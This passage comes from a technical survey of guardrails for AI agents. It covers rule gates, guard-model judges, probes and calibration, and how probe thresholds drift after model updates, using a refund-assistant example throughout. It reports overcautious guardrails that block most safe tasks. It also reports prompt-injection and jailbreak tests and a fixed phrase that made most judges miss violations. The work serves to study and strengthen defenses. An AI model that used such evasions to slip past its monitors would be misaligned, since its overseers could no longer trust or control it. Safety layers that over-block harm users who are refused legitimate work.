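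Some reasonable policies fail the first condition. Suppose the shop requires that an email to the customer eventually follow every refund. When the assistant proposes the refund, the email may still come, so blocking the refund would interrupt a sequence that might comply with the policy. The same is true at every later step, so the gate never has a reason to act, and if the email never comes, the money has already gone. The shop could instead require the email before the refund, which a gate can enforce. Software that held payments in a queue until the email went out could enforce the original policy, but only for actions that can wait.

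Ray also asks whether software can tell in advance if a set of rules would ever block anything, a check that would expose a rule with a mistyped condition. Software can do this for simple limits, where totals only go up and each is compared with a fixed number. No program can do it for every set of rules if the policy language allows two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero, which is a reason to prefer a simpler language.

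The exact guarantee holds only if the facts it relies on are true and every consequential call passes through the gate. LeanGuard's proof makes the same assumptions. The agent doesn't have to cooperate, because the guarantee covers every possible stream of proposals, including those from an agent that changes its plan after each refusal. It doesn't cover problems that refusals cause, such as delays and abandoned tasks.

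### When a model has to judge the condition

Fraud depends on meaning, so the shop needs a fallible judge to detect it. Let *β* be the judge's miss rate, and let *I* be the information the decision rests on. The judge's trade-off curve is

roc(*β*) = the lowest false-block rate of any rule that uses only *I* and misses at most a share *β* of violations.

A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best rule. It blocks a case when the ratio

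P(*I* given a violation) / P(*I* given a compliant action)

is high enough. No voting scheme, adaptive threshold or other wrapper that uses the same information can get below the curve.

In one of Ray's simulations, compliant actions have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, and violations have normally distributed scores with a mean of 2.5. Both have a standard deviation of 1. If the shop accepted missing 20% of violations, this judge would wrongly block 4.9% of compliant actions. It would wrongly block 19.6% if the shop accepted missing only 5% of violations, and 43.1% if it accepted missing only 1%.

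The theorem's limit depends on what "the same information" means. If *I* is one judge's score, a second judge adds information and the curve can move, which is how a probe and a classifier can do better together than apart. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges, the AUROC was 0.839, against 0.814 for the best of the three, with no test of whether the difference was due to chance. If *I* is the whole text, the theorem limits how well any reader of that text can do. Existing judges may be far from that limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out better guard models. It does show that an operator can't fix a poor judge by tuning its threshold.

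Extra context helps a judge only if the model is capable enough to use it. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice with identical wording, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. The wording was identical, so a judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in every pair.

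A judge's trade-off between missed violations and false blocks also depends on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a curated set of 60 tool calls, with 9% false blocks. On AgentDojo, a public test of agents, it caught only 54% of injected instructions, with 10% false blocks. Ray attributes the difference to the guard's training, because a guard trained to recognise harmful content only partly recognises unauthorised actions. That seems right, but the AgentDojo figure rests on only 35 instructions, which the guard classified without the surrounding conversation. Without that context, an instruction to send someone a file can look ordinary.

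### A certified miss rate and its price

An operator can still obtain a limited guarantee from a fallible judge, through a method called conformal calibration. The operator collects *n* known violations, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position

⌊(*n* + 1)*τ*⌋,

where *τ* is the highest acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 examples and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If future violations resemble the examples, the judge will on average miss at most 5% of them.

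With fewer than 19 calibration examples, the threshold position for a target of 5% missed violations rounds down to zero, and the only threshold that meets the target blocks everything. This happened to all 23 judges in Ray's test, because only half of the 35 violations were used for calibration. With a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

Longer tasks need more calibration data because each step adds another chance of a miss. If a judge misses 5% of violations and the misses are independent, an agent that makes 20 forbidden attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The simplest way to keep the risk for a whole 20-step task at 5% is to divide it by 20, which gives a target of 0.25% per step and requires a calibration set of at least 399 violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division but requires recorded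 tasks that resemble future ones.

The certificate also fails if someone can alter the judge's input. Ray added one fixed 16-token phrase to the violations without changing the actions they described. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges, with no clear increase for Llama 3.1 8B or the two Claude 4.5 models. The phrase would not have affected a spending limit, which doesn't depend on that text.

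### Why blocking changes the curve

The trade-off curve assumes a fixed stream of cases. In an agent, a refusal becomes part of the model's later input, so it can change which cases come next.

Ray proves that records of an agent running without a gate are not enough to determine how well the gate will work. For example, two agents could each take two steps, with a judge that gives every action the same score. Each agent's first action is a violation 10% of the time. If that action goes through, both agents always do something harmless next, so neither the ungated records nor the judge's scores can distinguish them. After a refusal, the first agent still does something harmless, but the second proposes a new violation 20% of the time. An operator who tolerates no violations has to block every first action, which wrongly stops 0.9 harmless actions per task on average. For the second agent,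 the operator also has to block every second action, which raises the average to 1.7.

Ray tested a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks containing planted instructions, with and without a judge in front of its tools.

| | No gate | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

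The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. Attacks also fell with the larger judge, but not by a statistically significant amount.

A second run compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can cause an agent to fail in a new way. Some of them may be noise, though, because the number of successful attacks on these tasks without any gate fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second, even though nothing had changed.

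Hong and colleagues found that agents completed at least as many tasks with exact checks as without them, perhaps because a clear refusal lets an agent try a permitted alternative. An operator therefore has to test a gate with the agent running, regardless of how the gate scores on recorded cases.

### Six guardrails on one household robot

Most papers test one kind of layer on data chosen for it, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated robot. A language model planned the robot's actions from 300 safe household instructions and 300 dangerous ones disguised with five published attack methods. The study measured how often a guardrail stepped in and whether the harm occurred in the simulator.

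The table gives results with GPT-4o as the planner, for versions of the guardrails that read only text.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks ending in harm | Attacks where it stepped in | Safe tasks where it stepped in | Its own time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, before each action | 35.6% | 19.5% | 3.4% | About 0 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier, on the instruction | 20.1% | 60.0% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
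| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier, on the plan | 21.2% | 55.6% | 21.7% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier, on the plan | 19.6% | 62.0% | 31.1% | Under 1 s |
| RoboSafe | Rules written by a language model, before each action | 5.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe has the lowest rate of harm, but a layer that blocked every task would score even better on that measure. RoboSafe barely distinguished attacks from safe tasks, intervening almost as often on the safe ones. With it, the robot completed only 11.3% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail.

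AgentSpec added little overhead and barely affected safe tasks, but it missed four attacks in five. It had stopped every hazardous task in its developers' own test, so the difference probably reflects which hazards the rules covered. Fixed rules can precisely target listed hazards while providing no protection against others.

Two other designs relied on language models at run time. A debate between several models cut harm to 13.4% but took 9.7 seconds per safe task. RoboGuard, which has a language model adapt its safety rules to each scene, cut harm to 23.9% and took 7.6 seconds. A product described as "rule-based" may therefore still be slow and fallible if a model writes or interprets its rules.

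Both classifiers caught fewer attacks when they also received the robot's camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenery dilutes the warning signs in the text. However, false alarms also fell. When Llama Guard read the plan, adding the image reduced false alarms from 21.7% to 11.7% but raised missed attacks from 44% to 66%. Part of this change may have come from the image making the classifier less likely to flag any input, as a higher threshold would. Results at a single threshold cannot separate that effect from a reduced ability to distinguish attacks from harmless inputs.

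### Allowlists and blocklists at Uber

Uber's *Persona Guardrail* compares listing what an assistant may do with listing what it may not. The lists are written in ordinary language, and a language model decides whether a message fits a description, so this is a learned layer with a written policy. The researchers tested five versions on 2,000 messages from users and assistants in four settings, including banking and travel. "Out-of-role" messages are off-topic requests or replies, and many are requests that would have been fine for a different assistant.

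| What the model received | Attacks caught | Out-of-role messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised after studying errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist caught most attacks but hardly any out-of-role messages. The shop could never list every subject unrelated to refunds, but it could describe a refund assistant's job in a page. Adding the blocklist to the revised allowlist caught 27 more unwanted messages but also blocked 46 more harmless ones. That is a poor trade-off in a test where half the messages were unwanted, and it would be worse in a real shop, where most are harmless.

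The benchmark favours allowlists because its labels come from the same allowlists that the guardrail enforces. There is better evidence that revising the list helps. A list revised using errors from one half of the data reached 96.0% accuracy on the other half, compared with 92.4% for the original list on the first half.

Uber has deployed the system and reports that it blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. Each call to the model typically took about 20 to 25 milliseconds in load tests, partly because the verdict is a single token, which leaves no room for a reason. The guardrail also checks messages one at a time and does not inspect tool calls, so it would not by itself detect an assistant gradually drifting out of its role.

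### Threats that rules can and cannot recognise

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) divides dangerous actions by whether their danger is visible in the text. A "lexical" threat has a fixed signature, such as a command that deletes an entire disk. A "semantic" threat looks harmless. For example, the same database command might fetch a few rows for a support question or copy every customer's details to an outsider. A pattern broad enough to catch the copying would also block the support query.

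To test the division fairly, Yang tried hard to make rules work. The existing system had 170 rules, and Yang added a set for cloud services, written after examining development examples. Yang then tested everything on 189 new actions. The scores are the percentage of verdicts that exactly matched the correct one, which could be allow, warn, block or send for review.

| Category | Label in the study | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
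|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent shell commands | Lexical | 73 | 77 | 82 |
| File settings | Mixed | 50 | 58 | 79 |
| Cloud credentials | Mixed | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Software build systems | Semantic | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Software packages | Semantic | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Monitoring | Semantic | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | Semantic | 29 | 29 | 86 |
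| All actions | | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The added rules did not improve scores for packages, monitoring or databases, and Yang concludes that the barrier is structural. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The rules raised scores by 12 and 13 points in two of the five categories labelled semantic. They also cut the share of dangerous actions allowed through from 52.9% to 33.3% without raising more false alarms. Each category has about 24 actions on average, so one action moves a score by roughly four points.

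If a harmless command and a theft are the same string, a judge that reads only the string can't tell them apart any more than a rule can. The judge also needs to know who asked and where the data is going. A rule can use the same information if it arrives as a trusted fact, such as a list of approved recipients. The judges' large lead in this test must therefore come from interpreting clues that nobody had turned into facts or patterns.

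The ranking reverses on a set of 630 actions built for the original system, where the rules scored 95.4% and the best judge 91.0%. The system's first version, described in *AgentTrust* (2026), scored 95.0% on its own benchmark, against 82.3% for a general model acting as judge. The judge took 1.35 seconds per action, about 780 times as long as the system.

Combining the rules with a judge worked best on the 630 actions. The judge could raise the severity of the rules' verdict, but only when it was confident. This raised accuracy to 98.3% and cut dangerous actions allowed through from 6.1% to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. On the 189 new actions, the combination did worse than the judge alone, because the rules flagged 22.4% of harmless actions and the judge could not clear them. Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand, and they differed between model providers.

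Two other experiments show how much the value of each part depends on the attacks. *CARE* (2026) checks commands that an agent wants to run on a computer. Its fixed checks accounted for most of its detection performance. Adding a judge only for selected cases raised the detection score (F1) from 85.0% to 85.6% and halved false positives. *MAS-Guard* (2026) protects groups of agents that send each other messages. Fixed checks on format, routing and permitted capabilities reduced successful attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%, which is within the margin of error. Checks on message topics reduced them from 7.8% to 5.1%, even with a guard protecting each agent.

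### The approaches side by side

| | Probe | Guard model | Steering | Rules | Schema with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of meaning | Content like its training examples | Broadest, and can follow a written policy | Traits that a direction captures | Only what its facts express | None |
| Guarantee | Error rates measured on test data | Error rates measured on test data | None about behaviour | Exact for calls that reach it, if the facts and policy are right | Exact for the form of a finished output, if the engine enforces the whole schema |
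| Running cost | Very low | A second model, unless a cascade limits its use | Low | Usually milliseconds | Can slow generation or speed it up |
| Explanation of a verdict | A score, sometimes tied to a passage | A category or written reason, if the design provides one | None | The condition that failed | A validator names the invalid field, but a mask gives no reason |
| Upkeep | New examples and retraining | New policy text or retraining | A new direction and broad tests | New rules for new cases | A new schema when the tool changes |
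| Access required | Activations | Text | Activations, with permission to change them | Tool calls and trusted records | Token scores, or a provider's setting |
| Portability | One version of one model | Any model | One version of one model | Any model that uses the same tools | Any model with a suitable engine |

The overheads in the table are for typical designs. A guard that works as an agent, planning its own checks, can be much slower than a trained classifier. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that one such guard, AGrail, took about eight times as long per check as a trained guard model and was substantially less accurate.

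The reason for a verdict is useful only if someone can act on it. When a rule check fails, the agent can see what is missing, but it can't tell from a probe's score of 0.93 what to correct. A guard model can write a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

### How much can an operator write down?

Hong and colleagues make the strongest empirical case for fixed rules. They examined every sentence of the written policies in two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for an in-car assistant, and added a policy for a medical-records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements within scope, or 74%. All but five of these needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, requiring a confirmation button, or sending a prewritten summary. They argue that developers often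 rely on a model for such requirements when a few lines of code would be enough.

The other 33 mostly concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. Code could enforce some of them in a cruder form. For example, one policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer's message exactly matches the word "compensation", but that would refuse a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble".

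The argument against relying on rules is that most harmful requests do not break any written rule. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 49 stated no requirements and another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a set of checkable rules that applied across its tasks. Hong and colleagues see this mainly as a failure to specify what safety means, but some of it surely reflects how hard safety is to specify, since nobody can list every way to word a request for help with fraud.

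The 74% figure therefore applies to requirements that someone had already stated precisely, for agents with narrow jobs. The medical policy, which language models wrote, had the lowest enforceable share, at 34 of 57. A count of requirements also gives little indication of how much harm each one prevents.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rules suit a refund assistant's actions because it can take only a few, but its replies can say anything, so a judge is better suited to checking them. A general-purpose agent with a command line can also take almost any action, which makes the case for judging its actions much stronger. A fixed limit on spending or deletion is still worth having, because it holds when the judge is wrong.

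*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that, in agents that improve themselves, a fixed check's rejection should override a model's approval, and never the reverse. This works well for the shop's refund limit but badly for loose keyword rules, as the false alarms in Yang's test show. An operator should therefore give a final veto only to rules that are nearly always right.

### A complete design for the shop

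The shop can now assign each of its five requirements to a layer.

| Requirement | Layer | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The refund call is well-formed | Constrained decoding, then an ordinary validator | The reply reaches its length limit |
| Refunds stay under $200 a day | A rule with a running total that includes pending refunds | A missing record, or another route to the money |
| The customer confirmed this refund | A rule that looks for a matching, unused button press | A confusing confirmation screen |
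| No reply helps with fraud | A guard model that reads each reply with the conversation before it | A misjudged conversation |
| The assistant keeps its role | Clear instructions, plus a guard model with an allowlist | Slow drift in which each message looks acceptable |

If the shop hosts its own model, it can save money by putting a probe in front of the fraud guard, and it can use a second probe to watch for drift. If it rents a model, it can run the whole design in the table with the provider's strict tool setting and text-based guards.

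The layers should run in a fixed order. The role check reads the customer's message before the assistant does. When the assistant proposes a refund, the validator and both refund rules check the call, and the fraud guard reads the conversation, all before the refund goes out. The fraud guard also reads each reply before the customer sees it. Any layer can stop the refund, and a guard model's approval cannot override the daily limit.

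In the earlier example of a $120 refund for a working kettle, the daily limit and the confirmation rule would each stop the call. But neither rule could have stopped the assistant from recommending "broken" as the refund reason that is hardest to check. Only the fraud guard had a chance of catching that reply.

More layers also mean more ways to stop an honest customer. Write *α*₁, *α*₂ and *α*₃ for the chance that each one wrongly stops an honest refund request. However the errors overlap, the chance *A* that at least one does so satisfies

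max(*α*₁, *α*₂, *α*₃) ≤ *A* ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃.

Suppose the role check wrongly stops 1% of honest requests, the refund rules stop 0.5% because a record is missing or late, and the fraud guard stops 0.05%. The combined rate is then at least 1% and at most 1.55%. If the errors are independent, it is

1 − 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 ≈ 1.54%.

Out of 10,000 honest requests, the layers would stop between 100 and 155.

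These rates are assumptions, and the last one, for the fraud guard, is optimistic. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic, but they detect dangerous subjects that rarely come up, while a refund assistant discusses damage claims all day. If the fraud guard's rate were 1%, the upper limit would be 2.5%. It also matters whether a rate applies to requests or to messages. If the role check wrongly stopped 1% of messages instead of 1% of requests, a customer who sent six messages would have up to a 6% chance of being interrupted by that check alone. The shop can make these errors less harmful by passing stopped requests to staff instead of refusing them.

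If two judges look for the same violation and either can block it, the chance that both miss it is no higher than the lower of their two miss rates. In the shop's design, only one layer looks for fraud, so the other layers do not reduce that layer's miss rate, but they do limit the loss. As long as every refund goes through the gate, fraudulent claims that get past the guard will cost the shop less than $200 per customer account per day. Someone with 50 accounts could still take almost $10,000 a day. The shop could prevent this only with another rule, such as a limit on total refunds across all accounts.

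## Whether a layer keeps its error rates after deployment

Most of the error rates in the shop's design are assumptions. Even a measured rate describes one threshold, one version of the protected model and one sample of traffic, and any of these can change after launch.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a deployed layer compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score 2.0 or more, and an update to the protected model moves every score by the same amount. The scores below are invented.

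| Prompt | Before the update | All scores up by 0.6 | All scores down by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Harmless B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Harmless C | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Harmful D | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Harmful E | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Harmful F | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
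| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The AUROC stays the same because the harmful prompt outscores the harmless one in eight of the nine possible pairs before and after each shift. But the layer over-blocks after the upward shift, stopping an honest customer it used to let through, and under-blocks after the downward shift.

Even without drift, a threshold can also catch fewer cases than a layer's AUROC suggests, because AUROC averages over many thresholds that no operator would use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with the words of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests when its threshold was set to keep false alarms below 5%. Some of the misses occurred because Gao had just 69 harmless examples for setting the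 threshold, which led to a strict value that flagged only 0.7% of harmless test inputs.

Gao also trained a probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC was 0.918, down from 0.934 for the earlier probe, but at a 10% false-positive target it caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the probe that did worse at that target. The result is tentative because Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar attempt at a 5% target cut detection from 72% to 57%.

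### How many cases a low rate needs

If a layer's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent harmless prompts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this probability is just under 5%. So an operator who sees no false positives in 3,000 harmless prompts can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* harmless prompts produce no false positives, the upper limit on the rate is 3/*n* at the same confidence level. If there is one false positive, the operator needs about 4,750 prompts to support the same 0.1% limit.

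The formula also applies to misses, so if a layer catches 59 out of 59 harmful cases, its miss rate is probably below 5%. A small shop may take a long time to collect 59 confirmed fraud attempts. The conformal method that Ray tested can set a threshold for the same 5% with only 19 examples. However, its guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples, while the 59 cases give 95% confidence about the one set the operator has.

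These counts assume independent cases, so ten rewordings of one prompt do not count as ten cases. The operator also has to decide whether a case is a single check or a whole task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes 40% per task when a task involves ten independent checks.

Gao measured false alarms per task in a test on AgentDojo, where each task consisted of ten attempts by an agent that had read a planted instruction. At a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. Other monitors, at thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, raised them on 19% to 20% of tasks. The test had only 75 tasks with harmless attempts, but Gao estimates the chance of such an overshoot at about 0.2% if the tasks used to set the threshold had resembled the test tasks.

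Another test, on web tasks, had 23 independent harmless cases. Gao's procedure needs 29 to set a threshold for even a 10% limit on false positives, so it set none and the monitor raised no alarms. A dashboard would show a false-positive rate of zero, although the monitor wasn't able to flag anything.

### Frozen probes under 16 model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much a fixed threshold's false-positive rate changes when the protected model is updated. They trained a linear probe for harmful prompts on one public model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the probe with the same threshold on that model's successor. They counted a threshold as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. They tested 16 updates to models with up to 9 billion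 parameters and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, giving 18 results.

In the first phase, six of the seven updates replaced a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the chat model built on it. The seventh replaced a base model with a newer version. The threshold blocked too many harmless requests in eight of nine results. In the worst case, an update to Mistral 7B, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Out of a million harmless requests, the threshold would flag about 151,000 instead of about 10,000.

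The second phase covered nine updates, which the researchers chose by a rule fixed in advance. Some were new releases of chat models, and others were single steps in the training that turns a base model into a chat model. The threshold over-blocked after two updates, under-blocked after one and stayed within the limits after six.

No AUROC in either phase moved by more than 0.0058. The table shows some of the results.

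| Update | Phase | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
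| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Tülu 3 8B, last training step | 2 | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |

The multiples are averages over 1,000 ways of dividing the harmless prompts, so the first one differs slightly from 15.12/1.01.

Over-blocking at least draws complaints. The Mistral chat update halved detection, and the operator would have seen only a welcome fall in false alarms.

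The first phase also used plain-text prompts throughout, while the second mostly used each model's chat format, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference between the phases to the kind of update. A team that replaces one chat model with the next is closer to the second phase, where three of nine thresholds failed. The direction of the drift in that phase depended on the probe's design. When the researchers had the probe read the prompt's last position instead of averaging over the user's message, and chose its layer again, none of the nine thresholds over-blocked.

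A company's own fine-tuning can also move a threshold. Shire and Kim trained copies of Mistral 7B on different datasets for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected model layer was 21 times its target with a safety dataset and 1.6 times its target with general instructions. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap remained at 100 and 400 steps. Training a model to be safer may disturb its safety probe more than ordinary training does.

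### Checking and re-setting the threshold

An operator can look for this drift without labelling anything new, by keeping the harmless prompts that set the threshold and running them through the updated model. Write *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ for the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ for the same figures afterwards, and *T* for the threshold. If *Q*(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies above *z*, the false-positive rate should change by a factor of about

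*Q*((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁) / *Q*((*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀).

Suppose harmless scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the update raises the mean to 0.5, the estimated rate rises to 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated rate rises to 6.4%. The spread matters because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail.

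Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer from the first phase, raising an alarm when the estimated rate doubled or halved. The check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the damaged cases. The operator hardly needs the formula, because counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold worked about as well, flagging 93.6% of the damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of the others.

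Counting flags reveals a change in the error rate only if there are enough stored prompts. At a 1% target, 1,000 prompts should produce about ten flags, and a doubling to 20 stands out. At a 0.1% target, they should produce about one, and a rise to two could easily be chance. An operator who wants to hold a 0.1% rate would need to store about 10,000 prompts.

To make the repair, the operator sorts the same prompts by their new scores and moves the threshold so that it flags 1% of them again. In the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine results. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses the same repair after fine-tuning that weakened a model's safety, keeping the probe's weights and moving only the threshold.

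Re-setting the threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. Before the Mistral update in the table's first row, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update it caught 79.1%, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. With the threshold re-set, it caught 35.1%. In most of the other results, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. Because the outcome varies, an operator also needs some labelled harmful prompts to measure the detection rate after re-setting the threshold.

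The stored prompts have to come from the same kind of traffic as the prompts used to set the original threshold, and they need protection from tampering.

### An earlier study that judged by AUROC

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, from June 2026, found that fine-tuning degraded linear probes far more often than quantization did. It tested probes for four tasks on two chat models and counted a drop of at least 0.05 in AUROC as large. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, caused a large drop in 1.9% of cases. The figure was 43% for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 54% for fine-tuning on top of a quantized model. Large drops were most common in probes for personal data (57% of cases) and least common in probes for refusal (8%).

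By these criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 probes would count as damaged, though 11 of their thresholds were. An update might also damage a probe but not its threshold. For example, it might scatter the scores of harmful prompts but not those of harmless prompts, which would lower the AUROC without changing the false-positive rate.

The measures explain only part of the difference. When Shire and Kim did their own LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC typically fell by 0.009, compared with 0.037 in the June study. The two projects used different models, data and training, and nobody has yet worked out which of these matters.

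The June study also reports recall, the share of harmful cases caught, at a false-positive rate of 1%. For harmfulness probes, AUROC typically fell by 0.024 while recall fell by 10 percentage points. Re-setting the threshold cannot recover this lost recall, because the measurement already uses a threshold that gives the 1% rate on the updated model. The estimate is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

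When an update damages the ranking itself, the operator has to change the probe or its input. The June study used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the original model's. This repaired all 111 damaged cases tested, where a repair meant recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting such a map. The false-positive rate remained more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 tests with one method and in 13 of 27 with the other. An operator who realigns activations still has to check the threshold afterwards.

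### When the ranking survives and the traffic changes

A third study shows how easily a stable AUROC can reassure researchers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and used them on two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse such probes.

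At the default threshold, however, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of another set of harmless prompts that only sound harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%.

Thresholds set on one dataset also failed on another, even with the model unchanged. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second, because those prompts scored lower. A shop's detection rate could fall in a similar way if it set its threshold on one style of fraudulent claim and customers began to use another. The shop would need new examples of fraud to detect this change, because the stored harmless prompts would not reveal it.

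Measuring how much the activations have moved is a poor substitute for measuring error rates. The updates in Tsatsos's study rotated the direction between harmless and harmful prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated drift by adding noise to a safety classifier's input vectors. A shift of about one degree reduced the classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is chance, while its confidence stayed high. Real updates, unlike random noise, apparently move related prompts together, so such a simulation may badly overstate the loss of AUROC and miss the drift in the threshold.

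### Differences between inference set-ups

Even an unchanged model can compute slightly different activations for the same input, because rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the server processes at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models under one set-up and compared their classifications under others.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where both runs had written the same text | Where the text differed |
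|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The last two columns divide the cases by whether the two runs chose the same tokens at the points that Khatri recorded. Nearly all the instability comes from differences in the generated text. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the replies then diverge. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the number of simultaneous requests led to different tokens by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. In a 32-bit format, the same change altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

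A probe's verdict can change when the model generates different text, without either verdict being wrong. The probes were about as accurate on the new text, with AUROC changing by at most 0.05 percentage points. But the changes can complicate an audit. If the shop's probe stops a reply and an employee reruns the conversation to see why, the model may write a different reply that the probe allows. The shop should save the original reply and score that.

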